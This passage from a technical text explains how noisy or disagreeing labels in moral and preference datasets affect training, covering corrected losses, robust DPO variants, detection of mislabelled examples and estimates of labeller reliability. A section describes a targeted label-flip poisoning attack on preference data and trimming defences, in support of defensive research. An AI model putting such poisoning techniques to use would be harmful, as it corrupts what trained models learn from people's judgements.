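and the two rates must add up to less than 1.

Suppose the error rate is $e = 0.2$ and the model puts a 90% probability on "wrong". The ordinary loss is 0.105 if the label is "wrong" and 2.303 if it is "acceptable". The corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. If "wrong" is the correct answer, the label is "wrong" 80% of the time, so the corrected loss averages $0.8 \times (-0.627) + 0.2 \times 3.035 = 0.105$, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label.

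Minimising the corrected loss also undoes the distortion of the probabilities. Let 900 of 1,000 scenarios be truly wrong. Labellers record "wrong" for 720 of these and, by mistake, for 20 of the other 100, which makes 74%. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.2}{0.6} = 0.9.$$

This calculation recovers the share, but it doesn't show which 180 of the 260 scenarios recorded as "acceptable" are mistakes.

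The correction also makes the estimate less precise. The variance per label is about six times as high as with clean labels ($0.74 \times 0.26 / 0.6^2 \approx 0.53$, compared with $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$). With 1,000 labels, the standard error rises from about 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points. The problem is worst with small datasets. On a heart-disease dataset of 270 cases, Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss reached 83% accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped, but only 57% with 40% flipped, when always giving the more common answer would score about 56%.

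Another weakness of the corrected loss is that it can fall without limit. As the model becomes certain of a recorded label, $L(\bar y)$ grows towards infinity and the formula subtracts it. A network large enough to memorise individual labels can therefore lower its loss by memorising the mistakes too. Natarajan and colleagues' proof assumes a bounded loss, so it does not cover this case. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) instead weights each of the two ordinary losses by the estimated probability that its label is correct. These weights are never negative, and the method did significantly better in practice than the corrected loss.

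### When the flip rate is unknown

At $e = 0.5$ the formula divides by zero. No other formula would help, because every group of scenarios is recorded as half "wrong" and half "acceptable", whatever the correct labels are. When $e$ is just below 0.5, the correction works only with enormous amounts of data.

When $e$ is above 0.5, labels are informative again, but only if the learner knows to reverse them. A recorded share of 74% fits a true share of 90% with $e = 0.2$ and a true share of 10% with $e = 0.8$ equally well. The labels alone can't distinguish these two cases, so the usual assumption that labellers are right more often than not has to come from outside the labels.

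A wrong guess below 0.5 gives a wrong share. If the recorded share is 74% and the true rate is 0.2, different guesses lead to these estimates:

| Guessed flip rate | Estimated share of wrong acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 110% |

The last estimate is impossible, so the labels do rule out a flip rate of 0.3. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) turns this kind of limit into an estimate. It takes the lowest probability that a model predicts for a recorded label in any case as the rate at which that label appears by mistake. For example, suppose labellers record "acceptable" least often for scenarios like torturing a dog for fun, and do so for 20% of them. The estimate of $e_w$ is then 0.2. This works only if there are scenarios for which "acceptable" is never correct. If the target is to predict how often members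 of the community accept an act, and a few sincerely accept acts like these, the method counts their views as labelling mistakes.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know the error rates as the bottleneck of these methods, and proposes a loss that does not require them. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy labels. This is reasonable if labels flip at random with probability $e$, because a model with true accuracy $A$ then scores $e + (1-2e)A$ on the noisy labels, and the ranking of models stays the same. When they entered rates that were off by 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy on six datasets mostly stayed close to the accuracy with the true rates. But accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the higher probability. A developer who needs the probabilities themselves needs much more accurate error rates.

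### The corrected loss in DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same correction to preference pairs. If $L(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss when the label marks $y_w$ as better than $y_l$, the robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w, y_l) - e\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}.$$

The robust loss pushes the chatbot towards the recorded choice harder than ordinary DPO does, by the same amount, $e/(1-2e)$, on every pair. On pairs with flipped labels the extra push is in the wrong direction, but it still helps on average because most labels are right. For a simple class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the method needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is about 2.8 times as many at $e = 0.2$ and 25 times as many at $e = 0.4$.

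An older remedy, label smoothing, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it: $(1-e)\,L(y_w, y_l) + e\,L(y_l, y_w)$. This discourages the model from being too sure of any label, but it moves the model's probabilities further from the truth. At $e = 0.2$, ordinary DPO learns a true 90% preference as 74%, and smoothing lowers it to 64%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on a small language model meant to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the ground truth, and they flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. On the classifier's scale, where 1 is best, DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 after the flips. With the flipped labels, smoothing scored 0.83 and the robust loss scored 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model instead, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust version raised it to 0.94.

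These flips followed the random-error model exactly, and Chowdhury and colleagues had discarded pairs with nearly equal scores. They also used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. Nobody knows the flip rate in that dataset, but a guess of 0.1 worked best. The robust loss improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing.

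### Correcting pairs one at a time

A single flip rate treats an obvious choice and a near-tie alike. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, released in August 2026, try to correct each pair separately. They treat every pair as a mixture of three states: clean, flipped or tied. The evidence is the chatbot's own margin $m$, the quantity to which the DPO loss applies $\sigma$. The margin is positive when training has moved the chatbot towards the recorded choice. The method works as follows:

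1. Standardise the margin to $z = (m - \mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of recent margins.
2. Give the clean state the score $z/\tau_1$, the flipped state $-z/\tau_1$ and the tied state $-|z|/\tau_2$, each plus a constant. The settings $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how sharply the scores respond to $z$.
3. Turn the scores into three weights that add up to 1, by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum.
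4. Mix three losses with these weights: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that is smallest when the margin is zero.
5. Blend the result with the ordinary DPO loss, relying on it more when one state clearly dominates. The first 7% of training uses ordinary DPO alone.

With Cho and colleagues' main settings and equal constants, a pair with $z = -1$ is weighted 91% as flipped, 6% as tied and 2% as clean. After the blending, about 70% of its loss favours the reversed label. But $z$ compares the pair's margin with the average margin, so it can be negative even when the chatbot agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.3 has $z = -1$, and the method pushes the chatbot towards the opposite choice.

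Cho and colleagues compared six methods against ordinary DPO in 57 combinations of training data, model and benchmark. A method's win rate is how often a judging model rated the response of a chatbot trained with that method above the response of one trained with ordinary DPO on the same data. PLC-DPO had the highest mean win rate, 60.5%, followed by rDPO with 55.5%.

| Training data | Comparisons | rDPO | PLC-DPO |
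|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 45.4% | 60.7% |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 78.9% | 74.3% |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 48.1% | 50.2% |
| All | 57 | 55.5% | 60.5% |

PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO comes from two of the four datasets, and rDPO's comes from HH-Golden alone. The rDPO in the table may not be Chowdhury and colleagues' method of the same name, because Cho and colleagues cite a different paper for it, on length bias, in their list of baselines. The table is therefore weak evidence about the corrected loss.

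The evidence for PLC-DPO is stronger on data with known label flips. With the original labels of Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, it did no better than DPO. After Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random, PLC-DPO won 72.3% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same flipped labels on Nectar-60k, and 69.5% on ORPO-mix-40k.

On HH-RLHF, the benchmark closest to moral judgement, results depended on the model. Models trained on UltraFeedback with PLC-DPO won 45.8% of comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters, 50.1% at 2.7 billion and 65.4% at 7 billion. Two other models of about 7 billion parameters also won more than 63%. Cho and colleagues suggest that stronger models produce more accurate margins.

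Because the method uses the chatbot's own margin to judge the labels, it can reinforce the chatbot's mistakes. For example, the chatbot may have come to favour writing the lie for the user who wants a message telling his boss that he is ill when he is not. Its margin is then negative whenever a labeller preferred the honest request for a day off, so the method may reverse that label and strengthen the chatbot's preference for the lie.

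Cho and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair received a higher flip weight than an untouched pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Extending the period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training barely changed this figure. Among the original labels, those with higher flip weights also tended to be the ones a separate reward model scored as doubtful. But that reward model was also the judge in the main comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge instead, PLC-DPO's win rate on one benchmark of 80 prompts fell from 76.9% to 61.3%, although it was still the best of the methods compared.

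In a less favourable test, the flipped labels were on hard pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, the weights identified the flipped pairs no better than chance. With 5% flipped, they did worse than chance, with an average flip weight of 0.07 for flipped pairs and 0.28 for untouched pairs. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights are not an audit of the labels, and that the margin may mislead when the chatbot and its starting version share systematic errors.

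### When someone chooses which labels to flip

Suppose a set of 1,000 preference pairs includes 50 about lying to an employer, and someone flips the labels on all 50. The flip rate is 5% overall but 100% on that topic. A correction with $e = 0.05$ still leaves the chatbot learning the opposite of what the labellers chose about such lies, because the topic has no correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones.

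*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) replaces the flip rate with a limit. It assumes that an attacker has flipped at most $K$ of $N$ labels and may have chosen any of them. The analysis covers models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the text. In these models, reversing the label on a pair of responses changes that pair's contribution to the training update by a fixed amount $s_i$, which is larger the more the two responses differ. The defender can calculate $s_i$ before training, without knowing which labels are right.

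The defence, called Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest impact $s_i$ and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the high-impact ones less weight. Neither version is designed to find the flipped labels. After trimming, the remaining flipped labels can shift the average update by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $\delta$ is the largest remaining $s_i$. If 50 pairs have an impact of 2 and the other 950 an impact of 0.5, the bound is about 0.026, compared with 0.1 for ordinary DPO.

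Trimming also discards good labels from the pairs whose responses differ most. Yang and colleagues bound this loss by $(K\delta + S)/N$, where $S$ is the total impact of the removed pairs. In the example the bound is 0.125, which is more than the shift of 0.1 that the attack could cause without any defence. Since $K$ flips can shift ordinary DPO by at most $S/N$, the guarantee alone can never show that trimming is better. Trimming helps when the discarded pairs would have taught the model much the same as the remaining ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs.

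### Do people err at random?

Under the random-error model, a labeller has a definite answer and sometimes misreports it. One way to test this is to check whether a person's choices are transitive. Someone who would save patient A over B, and B over C, should also save A over C. But people sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again, so a single violation proves little, and a proper test needs a model of how choices vary.

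Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) describe two such models in a commentary on another team's paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*. Under weak stochastic transitivity, also called the weak utility model, a person has one fixed ranking and chooses the higher-ranked option at least half the time. Under the random preference model, also called the random utility model, the ranking varies from one occasion to the next but is always transitive.

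*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested the random utility and weak utility models on the moral choices of 28 people, and everyone's choices were consistent with both. A stricter version of the weak utility model, which allowed only low error rates, performed poorly. A statistical comparison of the models favoured random utility.

The same choices can fit both models because different processes can produce the same frequencies. Suppose a woman ranks the patients a, b, c on 60% of days and b, c, a on the other 40%. She then chooses a over b 60% of the time, b over c every time and a over c 60% of the time. A woman who always ranks them a, b, c would produce the same frequencies if she made a mistake in 40% of her choices between a and either of the others. The corrected loss would be appropriate for the woman who makes mistakes, but it would erase a view that the other woman holds on 40%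 of days.

The study involved only 28 people, but its results do not support the idea that moral labels report fixed opinions with only occasional errors. Every participant satisfied the weak utility model, which allows error rates of up to 50% and a different rate for every pair. Suppose someone with a fixed ranking errs on 5% of easy comparisons and 35% of close ones. Their labels match the ranking 95% of the time on easy comparisons and 65% on close ones, and an accurate correction would raise both figures to 100%. A correction based on the average error rate of 20% instead gives an impossible 125% for the easy comparisons and 75% for the close ones.

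## Finding mislabelled examples in a dataset

The corrections for random error estimate how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. Detection methods are meant to identify the individual wrong labels, so that a team can delete them, change them or ask people to review them.

### Mislabelled, hard and ambiguous examples

An example is mislabelled if its recorded label differs from the one the target requires. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, point to a rule in Social-Chem-101, a dataset that tags rules with moral foundations. The rule "People should temper honesty with compassion, especially when it comes to family" lacks the tag "care". If the tags are supposed to record the values a text expresses, this omission is almost certainly a mistake.

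A hard example is correctly labelled, but a model or a hurried labeller easily gets it wrong. Suppose someone writes, "I gave my neighbour back his knife while he was shouting that he would stab his brother." The label "wrong" is correct under almost any target, but most scenarios about returning borrowed things are labelled "acceptable".

An ambiguous example supports more than one label. For instance, "I told my sister's husband where she was" describes a harmless act if she was late for dinner, but a terrible one if she was hiding from him.

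Deleting mislabelled examples improves a dataset, but most signals used to detect them also pick out ambiguous examples and hard ones, which the model needs to learn from. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this overlap in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were hard in the intended sense, with one labelled object that no classifier recognised. Guo could measure this because other researchers had relabelled all 50,000 images, but moral datasets rarely have anything comparable.

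### Signals from the labels and the texts

The simplest signal is disagreement among labellers. Entropy measures it as

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of an item's labels that are of type $j$. Take the man who reads his partner's messages while she sleeps, with three labels of "wrong" and two of "acceptable":

$$H = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 \text{ bits}.$$

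With two possible labels, the entropy of an item's votes ranges from 0 bits for a unanimous vote to a maximum of 1 bit, and a four-to-one split gives 0.722 bits. An entropy filter removes the items with the highest entropy, along with all their labels.

*Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that disagreement can indicate error in settings where only one label can be correct. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) finds that the practice of excluding low-agreement items also assumes a single correct label. But moral texts often have more than one correct tag. The tags for the tweet about Freddie Gray's death have an entropy of 2.52 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six tags, although "harm" and "cheating" can both be right. Mokhberian and colleagues give two other high-entropy tweets. One is "no justice, no peace", which was tagged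 "degradation" and "non-moral", though they think neither tag fits. The other welcomes the arrest of six police officers, and its tags depend on what the labeller thinks of the police. Entropy can't distinguish a text that expresses several values from a labelling mistake or a political disagreement. It is also zero when five people make the same mistake, or when only one person labelled the item.

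The silhouette coefficient scores each label separately. A language model first turns every text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. If a labeller gave a text the tag $l$, let $a$ be its average distance from the other texts tagged $l$, and $b$ its average distance from the texts with the nearest other tag. Then

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Suppose one labeller tags a tweet "degradation" and another tags it "authority". The tweet's average distance is 1.2 from the texts tagged "degradation", 0.9 from those tagged "authority" and more than 1.2 from those with each other tag. The "degradation" tag scores $(0.9-1.2)/1.2 = -0.25$ and the "authority" tag scores 0.25. A silhouette filter deletes the "degradation" tag because it scores lower, but can keep the tweet with its "authority" tag.

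This assumes that similar texts should have similar labels. The scenario about the neighbour's knife probably lies near harmless ones about returning tools, so its correct label could get a low score.

### Signals from a trained model

A classifier's confidence during training is another signal that an example may be mislabelled. Confidence here means the average probability that the model assigns to the example's recorded label over successive passes through the data. Networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions, so mislabelled examples usually have low confidence, but so do correctly labelled examples that are hard to classify.

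Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turn predicted probabilities into an estimate of which labels are wrong:

1. Train a model on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest, rotating the parts so that the model never assesses a label it was trained on.
2. For each label, average the predicted probability of that label over the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
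3. Count an example as mislabelled if a different label reaches its own threshold. If several labels do, choose the most probable.
4. Use the counts to estimate how often each label replaces each other one, remove the suspect examples and train on the rest, with weights that compensate for the removals.

If the thresholds are 0.8 for "wrong" and 0.6 for "acceptable", a scenario labelled "acceptable" counts as mislabelled when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.85, but not when it gives 0.7. The thresholds compensate for a model that is generally too sure of one label.

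Confident learning, like the model with two error rates, assumes that every example has one true label and that the chance of an error depends only on that label. The second assumption fails if, for example, labellers excuse lies to employers but not lies to spouses.

A classifier can also disagree with a label because it was trained with a different labelling standard. Nguyen and colleagues noticed the missing "care" tag because their classifier, Mformer, gave the rule a very high score for care. But they had trained Mformer to count a value as present if even one labeller had tagged it, so some of its disagreements with Social-Chem-101 may come from this looser standard. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* warns of the opposite problem, in which a model shares a labeller's mistake and the error can go undetected because the two agree.

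Influence functions compare the labels with a trusted set, a small collection of labels accepted as correct. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. The influence of a preference pair $d$ is how fast the loss on the trusted set would change if the pair counted slightly more in training:

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(d).$$

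Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the pair's own loss, $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(d)$ approximates how the model's weights would move, so there is no need to retrain the model. A positive influence means that the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set, so its label is suspect.

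Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour longer responses. Using a trusted set of good short responses, their method ranked a flipped pair as more suspect than an untouched one 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For flips that favoured flattery, the figure was 71%. When they looked for mistakes in the original labels, people checked the 100 most suspect pairs and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. In a random 100, they judged 13 mislabelled. The method therefore finds errors much faster than random checking, but deleting everything it flags would also discard many good labels.

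The trusted set determines what counts as an error. If its labels rate an honest request for a day off above a lie about being ill, labels that favour the lie will look harmful, whereas reversing the trusted labels would make those that favour the honest request look harmful.

### The noise audit of moral-foundation data

Mokhberian and colleagues tested entropy and silhouette filtering on three collections of moral data: 16,123 Reddit comments, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, and a corpus of news articles. At least three trained labellers tagged each Reddit comment. For the news articles, the organisers randomly assigned each of 557 crowdworkers one moral foundation per article, and the workers highlighted passages that they thought reflected it.

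The researchers removed the texts with the highest entropy, the labels with the lowest silhouette scores, or the same share of data at random. They then used 70% of the remaining data for training and 30% for testing. They trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, to predict each text's most popular tag. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

Silhouette filtering improved the classifiers on all three collections. Entropy filtering clearly helped on Twitter, helped only slightly on Reddit and did not help on news. Removing examples at random did not help, so the gains did not come from having less data.

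The news result reflects how the organisers collected the labels. Many passages had only one highlight and so had zero entropy, even if the highlight was a mistake. When highlights for different foundations overlapped, entropy was high even though the workers had answered different questions.

Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before splitting them, so filtering also made the test easier. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of 800 clear texts and 55% of 200 contested ones, or 83% overall. If a filter removes 150 of the contested texts, the same classifier scores about 88%. Random removal doesn't control for this, because it leaves the proportions of clear and contested texts unchanged. Silhouette filtering may also change a text's most common tag, moving the test's answers towards those of similar texts.

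Classifiers also became more confident after silhouette filtering, which Mokhberian and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer mislabelled examples remained. But average confidence would rise too if the filter had removed hard cases that were correctly labelled.

A fair test would split the data first, filter only the training part, and score every classifier on the same unfiltered test set, with separate scores for clear and contested texts. The test labels would need careful checking, because a classifier that has learned to avoid the labellers' mistakes is marked wrong wherever the test labels contain the same mistakes.

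### Later and fairer tests

An earlier experiment on offensive language comes closer to this design. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five labels for each of 10,753 tweets and controlled the level of agreement separately in the training and test data. A classifier trained on 900 unanimous tweets scored 0.746, where 1 is perfect, and one trained on 900 tweets with three-to-two splits scored 0.639. Training on 1,800 tweets with unanimous or four-to-one votes gave 0.755, and adding the 900 three-to-two tweets lowered the score only to 0.745.

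Leaving the most contested tweets out of training therefore raised the score by just 0.01. With an extra round of training on another dataset of abusive language, the gain shrank to 0.004. Scores were much lower on contested test tweets, so filtering a test set can easily produce a larger apparent improvement than filtering the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues read the closely split tweets and concluded that most of the disagreement came from different interpretations, not careless labelling. One such tweet, "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!", is hard to judge without knowing what it replies to.

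A later study of the Twitter corpus supports this view. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) told a classifier who had labelled each tweet, and its average score for predicting individual labels rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. If disagreements were only random slips, this information would not have helped. But the improvement doesn't prove that the differences are moral, because someone who labels every tweet "non-moral" to finish sooner is also predictable.

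These experiments measure how well classifiers predict labels, but *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detection signals find actual mistakes. Four people labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, and gave their reasons. At least a month later, they judged everyone's reasons, including their own. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reasons for it.

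About 15% of the labels were errors by this standard. The 100 labels with the lowest training confidence included about 24 errors. The 100 labels chosen by the fewest people included 42, and the 100 picked by the language model GPT-4, which could also read the reasons, included 46. The best overall ranking sorted labels by how few people had chosen them and broke ties by training confidence. Like moral labels, these labels contain a mixture of mistakes and legitimate differences, though the task isn't a moral one.

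*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 methods for cleaning preference pairs on four datasets. It evaluates each method by testing the chatbot trained on the cleaned data, using prompts that the cleaning had not touched. In the method that did best overall, the developer deletes a pair if most of six reward models score the response that the labeller rejected higher than the one the labeller chose. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, this raised the chatbot's average score on a separate reward model from 6.32 to 8.48. Flipping the labels of those pairs instead of deleting them lowered the score to 3.18.

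One reason is that many suspect pairs have no correct label to restore. Both responses may be harmful, or the prompt may be too vague for a good answer. The results were also erratic. Deleting only the pairs that all six models voted against, which should be the safest deletions, lowered the score on PKU-SafeRLHF to 3.27. Yeh and Li had no ground truth for the labels, so they couldn't say how many of the deleted pairs were mislabelled or how many mislabelled pairs they had missed.

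### When philosophers relabel the data

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), trained philosophers relabelled 100 random items from each of the three ETHICS categories based on moral theories (utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics). They judged that a considerable share of the items had a poor scenario, a poor label or both. They consider their labels more expert than the crowdworkers', and they point out that none of the dataset's creators has professional training in ethics.

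Whether that expertise helps depends on what the labels are meant to record. The utilitarianism labels record which of two situations a typical American would judge more pleasant, and training in philosophy doesn't make someone better at predicting that. One of the philosophers' objections to this category is to the question rather than the answers, since only one form of utilitarianism, hedonism, is about pleasantness alone.

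Experts would not settle every label even in a dataset of photographs. According to Guo, two separate relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. Philosophers correcting a moral dataset would therefore probably add some of their own views.

A complaint that a scenario lacks needed context would be easier to check, because the philosopher can name the missing fact and anyone can see whether the scenario contains it and whether the answer depends on it. For the disputed labels, a team could show the philosophers' reasons to the original labellers. A labeller who replies "I misread that" has made an error by their own standard. But if the labeller understands the reasons and keeps their answer, changing the label replaces their view with the philosopher's.

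### What cleaning removes

One Reddit user was planning a Catholic wedding and invited his atheist friends only to the party, to spare them a long ceremony. Nguyen and colleagues counted 471 comments that judged him in the wrong and 397 that did not. His defenders were more likely to appeal to care for his friends, and his critics to fairness. The entropy of this vote is 0.995 bits, so this post would be among the first that an entropy filter removes.

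People tend to ask for moral advice about disputed cases like this one, not obvious ones. Training only on the remaining posts would give a model few examples of reasonable people disagreeing, so it might answer the groom with more confidence than the votes justify.

Filters can also remove some groups' labels more often than others'. Suppose that one labeller in ten thinks eating meat is wrong. The texts they label "wrong" lie among texts that the other nine label "acceptable", so a silhouette filter tends to delete the minority's labels first, which can leave the data looking almost unanimous. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest balancing removals across demographic groups or prioritizing keeping labels from minorities. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* describes another option, which is to move difficult items into a separate evaluation set.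 The model still doesn't learn from these items, but its developers can see how it answers questions on which people disagree.

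## Estimating how far each labeller can be trusted

Detection methods usually examine labels one at a time. A team can also examine the labellers, because someone who clicks "acceptable" on every scenario to finish sooner spoils many labels in the same way. With an answer key, the team could measure each labeller's reliability by counting errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without one. They studied patient records, which can contain mistakes even when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

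The method relies on the fact that accurate people tend to agree with one another, while people who guess match others only by luck.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same 1,000 scenarios "wrong" or "acceptable". Each pair's agreement score is the share of scenarios they label the same minus the share they label differently.

| Pair | Matching labels | Agreement score |
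|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 580 | 0.16 |
| Ana and Cleo | 580 | 0.16 |
| Ben and Cleo | 520 | 0.04 |

Let $p$ be the probability that a labeller gives the correct label, whichever label that is. The quantity $2p-1$ is the labeller's edge over guessing: 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a coin-flipper and negative for someone who is usually wrong. Two people match when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement score is therefore the product of their edges:

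$$C_{AB} = (2p_A - 1)(2p_B - 1).$$

Three pairs give three equations with three unknowns. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, solve them by multiplying Ana's two scores and dividing by the score of the other pair, which cancels Ben's and Cleo's edges:

$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64.$$

Ana's edge is 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives Ben and Cleo an edge of 0.2, so each is right 60% of the time.

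Suppose Ana answers "wrong" and the other two answer "acceptable". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, Ana's answer multiplies the odds of "wrong" by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and Ben's and Cleo's each divide them by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. The odds are then $9/1.5^2 = 4$, or 4 to 1 for "wrong", although a majority vote would give "acceptable". Bonald and Combes prove that the best rule weights each person's vote by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Ana's weight is 2.20 and the others' is 0.41, so it would take six labellers like Ben to outvote her. With only these three, the weighted vote always follows Ana and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

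These estimates can be very sensitive to chance. Luck typically moves the number of matches between Ben and Cleo by about 16. With 536 matches instead of 520, the formula puts Ana's accuracy at 80%, and with 504 it gives an impossible 139%. Bonald and Combes show that in hard cases the number of scenarios needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the weaker labellers' edge, so halving that edge multiplies the number needed by about sixteen.

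### The same numbers with the answers reversed

The equation for Ana fixes only the square of her edge, so her edge could also be −0.8. She would then be right 10% of the time, and Ben and Cleo would each be right 40% of the time. All three agreement scores would stay the same, because reversing the signs of two edges leaves their product unchanged. More scenarios would not show which set of accuracies is correct, since both predict the same pattern of answers.

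But the two solutions lead to opposite conclusions. When Ana says "wrong" and the others say "acceptable", the odds are now 4 to 1 for "acceptable". The same problem arose with a single flip rate, where 0.2 and 0.8 fitted the same data. We can choose between the two solutions only by assuming that labellers beat chance. Bonald and Combes need this to hold only on average, so a few labellers can usually be wrong as long as the edges add up to a positive number.

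A few labels from a trusted source can replace this assumption by showing which solution is correct. If all three labellers call a scenario "wrong", the probability that they are right is 95% under the first solution and 5% under its mirror image. If the trusted source also labels that scenario "wrong", this favours the first solution by about 20 to 1. A few labels may not be enough if the labellers are right about some topics and wrong about others.

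### The Dawid-Skene model and how to fit it

The example assumed that half the acts were wrong and that each person was equally accurate on wrong and acceptable acts. The Dawid-Skene model drops both assumptions. It has three parts:

- Every scenario has one correct label, which nobody observes.
- Every labeller has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each correct label.
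- Once the correct label is fixed, one person's answer carries no information about another's.

The error table for someone who hesitates to accuse might look like this:

| Correct label | Answers "wrong" | Answers "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | 60% | 40% |
| acceptable | 10% | 90% |

When this labeller calls an act "wrong", the odds that it is wrong rise by a factor of 6, whereas an answer of "acceptable" lowers them by a factor of only 2.25. The model can therefore treat the labeller's rare "wrong" answers as stronger evidence than their more common "acceptable" answers.

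If $s$ is the share of acts that are wrong, the probability that "wrong" is correct for a scenario is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{s\prod_j w_j}{s\prod_j w_j + (1-s)\prod_j a_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the probability that labeller $j$ gives the recorded answer when "wrong" is correct, and $a_j$ is the same probability when "acceptable" is correct. The formula needs the error tables, and filling in the tables needs the correct labels. Dawid and Skene get around this by alternating between the two, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation, or EM:

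1. Guess the probability that "wrong" is correct for each scenario, for example by using the share of labellers who said so.
2. Fill in every error table as if these probabilities were facts. A scenario with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a wrong act and 0.3 of an acceptable one. The average probability becomes the new $s$.
3. Recalculate each scenario's probability with the formula.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

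Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo's answers follow the model exactly. Then all three agree on 340 scenarios, Ana is outvoted on 180, and Ben and Cleo are each outvoted on 240. Starting from the vote shares, EM, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", first gives accuracy estimates of 72% for Ana and 70% for the others. After five more rounds the estimates are 74% and 65%, and they take well over a hundred further rounds to come within a percentage point of the true 90% and 60%.

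Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that EM can stop at a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall, so the starting guess matters. If step 1 assumed that the minority was right, EM would end at the mirror-image solution, with Ana's accuracy at 10%. Starting from the vote shares means assuming that labellers do better than chance.

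*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) avoids the alternation. It calculates the covariance between every pair of labellers, which measures how far their answers rise and fall together. It then uses the resulting matrix to rank the labellers by balanced accuracy, the average of a labeller's accuracy on wrong acts and on acceptable ones. This method also cannot distinguish a ranking from its reverse.

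### Careless labellers and difficult scenarios

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) adapts the model to people who don't always try. In MACE, a labeller either gives the correct label or answers carelessly, from a personal habit unrelated to the item. Someone who pays attention 70% of the time and otherwise clicks "acceptable" correctly labels every acceptable act and 70% of the unacceptable ones. A labeller's trust score is the estimated share of items they pay attention to.

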